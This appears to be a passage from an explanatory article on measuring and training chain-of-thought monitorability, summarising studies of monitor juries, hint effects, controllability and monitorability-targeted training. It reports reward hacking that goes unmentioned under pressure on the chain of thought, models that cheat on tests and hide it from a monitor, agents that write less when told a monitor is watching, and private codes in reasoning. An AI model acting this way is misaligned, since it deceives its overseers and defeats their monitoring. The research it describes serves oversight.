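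A jury of three OpenAI models then labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury's label matched the human label in 42% of cases, while labelling everything correct would have matched 53%. Across three reasoning models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and 27 as partly correct. Two people agreed with each other far more (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than the jury agreed with either of them (about 0.15).

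The 42% probably overstates the failure, because Li and colleagues deliberately included more monitor errors in the test set than a random sample would contain. When they merged "partly correct" with "incorrect", the jury scored 66% against the same 53% baseline, but the difference was not significant. A jury of models from three companies scored 71%, which was significant in an exploratory test. So the jury could extract some information from the analyses but was poor at telling a wrong analysis from a partly correct one. These results are not evidence that the traces were unfaithful.

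### A monitor that didn't need the trace

In the other case study, the monitor succeeded. DeepSeek-14B answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts included a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. On 48 questions, it answered correctly without this hint but chose the professor's answer with it. GPT-5.4, the monitor, correctly judged whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases of a balanced sample.

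However, GPT-5.4 also had the answer key. Every changed case ended in the hinted answer and every unchanged case in the correct one, so checking only the final answer against the key would also give 22 out of 22. The test therefore gives no evidence that reading the trace helped.

Li and colleagues then looked for a place in the network where the hint took effect. They copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how much of the preference for the correct answer returned:

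$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's raw score for the correct option minus its score for the hinted one. If $m$ is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, then $R = 3/6 = 0.5$. A place that carries the hint's influence should give a higher $R$ for answers that the hint changed than for answers that it didn't. Only one of seven analyses, a search across layers and positions, found such a difference, and it didn't replicate on new cases. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it.

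Li and colleagues use these results to fill in a statement for a university that wants to audit an AI tutor. They license flagging answers swayed by a hint, conditionally license treating the answers as based on the written reasoning, and do not license showing students the traces as accounts of how the model reached its answers. The licence to flag answers has little practical use, since a university with an answer key could compare the answers directly.

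The example also shows that the rules can discourage testing. The link from model to trace counts as unsupported because the tests were inconclusive, while the link from trace to output counts as assumed because nobody tested it. A team that runs a small, inconclusive test can therefore lose a conditional licence that it would have kept by skipping the test. Marking inconclusive results separately from negative ones would reduce the incentive not to test.

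### Filling in the form for a latent decoder

Suppose a paper claims that "a decoder recovers 80% of the steps in this latent model." Continuous states don't fit neatly into the four tiers, because they are internal activations and also the raw trace. The decoder's output is closer to a processed trace. The statement therefore needs an extra link, from the states to the decoded text. All the figures in this example are invented:

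| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | A monitor checks the model's arithmetic from decoded text |
| Property | Decoder accuracy, as the share of reference steps whose results the decoder lists |
| Scope | CODI on GPT-2; 400 test problems that it solved, with 1,000 reference steps in total |
| Access and artifact | Six continuous states per problem; the logit lens's top ten tokens for each |
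| Comparison | Wrong steps built from the same numbers |
| States → decoded text | Supported: the lens lists 80% of the reference steps and 35% of the wrong ones |
| States → answer | Assumed. Test: swap the state that encodes a result and check for the predicted answer |
| Decoded text → monitor | Unsupported: on 100 problems that the model got wrong, a monitor caught 31 errors with the decoded text and 30 without it, with equal false alarms |

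The evidence supports the conclusion that, on problems this model solves, the logit lens lists 80% of the results in a reference solution, compared with 35% of wrong results built from the same numbers. It gives only conditional support to the claim that the model uses the reference results. It does not support the claim that a monitor can check the model's arithmetic from the decoded text, which was the intended use.

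The original sentence also assumes, in the phrase "the steps in this latent model", that the model followed the reference solution. The 80% is a share of steps, not of fully decoded solutions. If the decoder found each step independently, it would find all the steps of a three-step solution only $0.8^3 = 51\%$ of the time.

### Following a score from one model to the next

A developer who repeats a measurement for each new model also has to separate changes in the model from changes in the measurement. For example, Qwen3's readability score fell when Emmons and colleagues used a different grader on the same traces. The simplest safeguard is to store old traces and grade them again whenever the grader changes.

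Old models also need testing when a new measure appears. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning better than any later model tested by October 2026. Nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark for this didn't exist yet.

Readability scores near 100% leave little room to see improvement, and they may stay there while monitoring gets harder. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, and colleagues at OpenAI therefore study two *proxies*, which are quantities that should move with monitorability without measuring it:

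- *Capability without written reasoning* is how hard a problem the model can solve when it has to answer directly. It improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that the model predicts text better before any further training.
- *Controllability* is how well the model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it.

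Pachocki and colleagues call these proxies imperfect, but based on both, they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable without written reasoning, and asks all the leading labs to publish this relationship for their own models.

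The test of controllability comes from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to avoid a keyword or write only in lowercase. The score is the share of chains that comply. Leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, and their chains often included remarks about failing to comply but still did not comply.

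In that study, controllability fell more than tenfold as one small open model went through reinforcement learning, whereas the November work found that reinforcement learning can raise it. Both results can hold because the effect may depend on the model and the training, but neither can be used to predict controllability without measuring it.

Both proxies are indirect because they measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it does. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out every step, and one that can leave out a keyword when told to may never hide anything unprompted. Low scores don't guarantee a faithful trace either, since the small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested left out most hints without being told to. OpenAI acknowledges that monitorability could decline for other reasons even if controllability stays low, for instance if developers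 train directly on chains of thought.

Researchers can also test monitorability directly, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) does. But a direct test needs examples of the behaviour and a monitor, and a better monitor can raise the score even while the traces become less informative. The proxies don't depend on a monitor, so they can detect changes that a direct score misses.

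### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests leading models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include actions and outputs as well as reasoning, so only part of this trend concerns the legibility of reasoning.

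That part includes both of OpenAI's proxies. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but they differ nearly sevenfold.

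Earlier models would therefore have needed written reasoning to solve a benchmark of 20-minute problems, but GPT-6 Astra can probably answer many of the questions without it. A chart of readability over time could stay flat even as the chain of thought contributed much less to the answer. The chart would show this change if it also plotted the share of questions that each model fails without written reasoning.

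AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to do this, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the findings include no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

Test conditions can also change the trace. The same article reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that evaluators were reading it. A readability score would not detect the first effect, since a short trace can be clear. Researchers can check for it by running the same tasks with and without a monitoring notice and comparing the length and completeness of the traces.

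### When the score becomes a training target

A developer who sees a score fall may want to train the model to raise it. This risks teaching the model to produce whatever raises the score while the property the score used to track gets worse.

In the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, Google DeepMind reports a related effect from a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought. The run was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) rose by 26% in the solutions, while words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, so the pressure on the chain of thought is the likely cause.

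If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126. The model would have mentioned 80 of them in its reasoning, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a decrease and taken it for an improvement.

A small amount of such training may do little harm. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded after investigating that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

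Anwar and colleagues, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should train for monitorability, but without using a monitor's verdicts. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{\pi}_i}, \qquad \bar{\pi}_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{k}\; \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$$

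where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to an output, $\bar{\pi}_i$ is the average of that probability over all $n$ chains, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own chain than after the others. Averaged over many samples, it estimates the mutual information between chain and output given the prompt.

Suppose the model writes two chains for the problem about John's books, one correct and one containing the mistaken figure of 1,000 pages. The answer "60" has a probability of 0.9 after the correct chain and 0.1 after the mistaken one. If the answer is treated as a single token, the reward for the correct chain is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, where 0.5 is the average of the two probabilities. If "60" had a probability of 0.9 after both chains, the reward would be zero.

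A model could also earn this reward by using a private code, such as starting its chain with "John" when it will answer 60 and "the writer" when it will answer 50. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalizing changes in how likely each output is after a given chain. They also cap the reward for chains that are already the most informative, so that training concentrates on the rest.

One experiment started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it from a monitor. Cheating here means passing the visible tests but failing hidden ones.

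| Training | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85 programs in 100 to 17. Most of that drop came from a change in behaviour, because the figure would have fallen to 26 even if the detection rate had stayed at 1.4%. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *replacement*, in which the model reasons and acts differently, from *revelation*, in which it acts the same way but discloses more. Replacement is welcome here, but it doesn't make the trace a better record of the remaining behaviour. The higher detection rate suggests some revelation, although the programs that still cheated may have been easier to catch.

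The gains also appeared in an ordinary, undamaged model. On three sets of harmful requests, two language-model monitors and a probe all became better at predicting whether the model's response would be safe. On one set, HarmBench, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. Neither the monitors nor the probe took part in the training, so the model can't have learned to suit any one of them.

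There is weaker evidence that the reasoning came to matter more for the answer. Using the method of Du and colleagues, the team counted traces with at least one stretch of reasoning that clearly changed the likely answer. The share rose in all six comparisons, but by only 1.5 to 8 percentage points, and the confidence intervals overlapped each time. The traces also got longer, which makes them more likely to contain such a stretch. On a set of ethical questions, they roughly doubled in length while the density of such stretches fell.

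Anwar and colleagues say that their method avoids training against a monitor, because it needs neither a monitor nor labels. That removes one way for a score to go wrong, but the model could still exploit the reward. A chain containing the statement "the answer is 60" is highly informative about the output, and the penalty wouldn't prevent this, since an untrained model would also answer 60 after reading it. The model could therefore raise its reward by stating its conclusions more clearly without adding any steps. GPT-OSS-120B's completeness ratings improved, which suggests that this wasn't all that happened, because a bare answer scores low on the Emmons rubric.

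After such training, neither the mutual information between chain and output nor a reader's success at predicting the output from the chain is independent evidence about the model. More independent checks include completeness ratings, interventions on single steps, hints that were absent from training, and controllability. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in controllability on graduate-level science questions after adjusting for chain length, so the training doesn't seem to have taught the model to manipulate what it writes.

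The method doesn't carry over directly to latent models. Because Coconut's states are deterministic, every $z_k$ in the formula would be identical and the reward would always be zero. A developer would have to add noise to the states and then would need a penalty for private codes that works on vectors whose ordinary meaning nobody knows.
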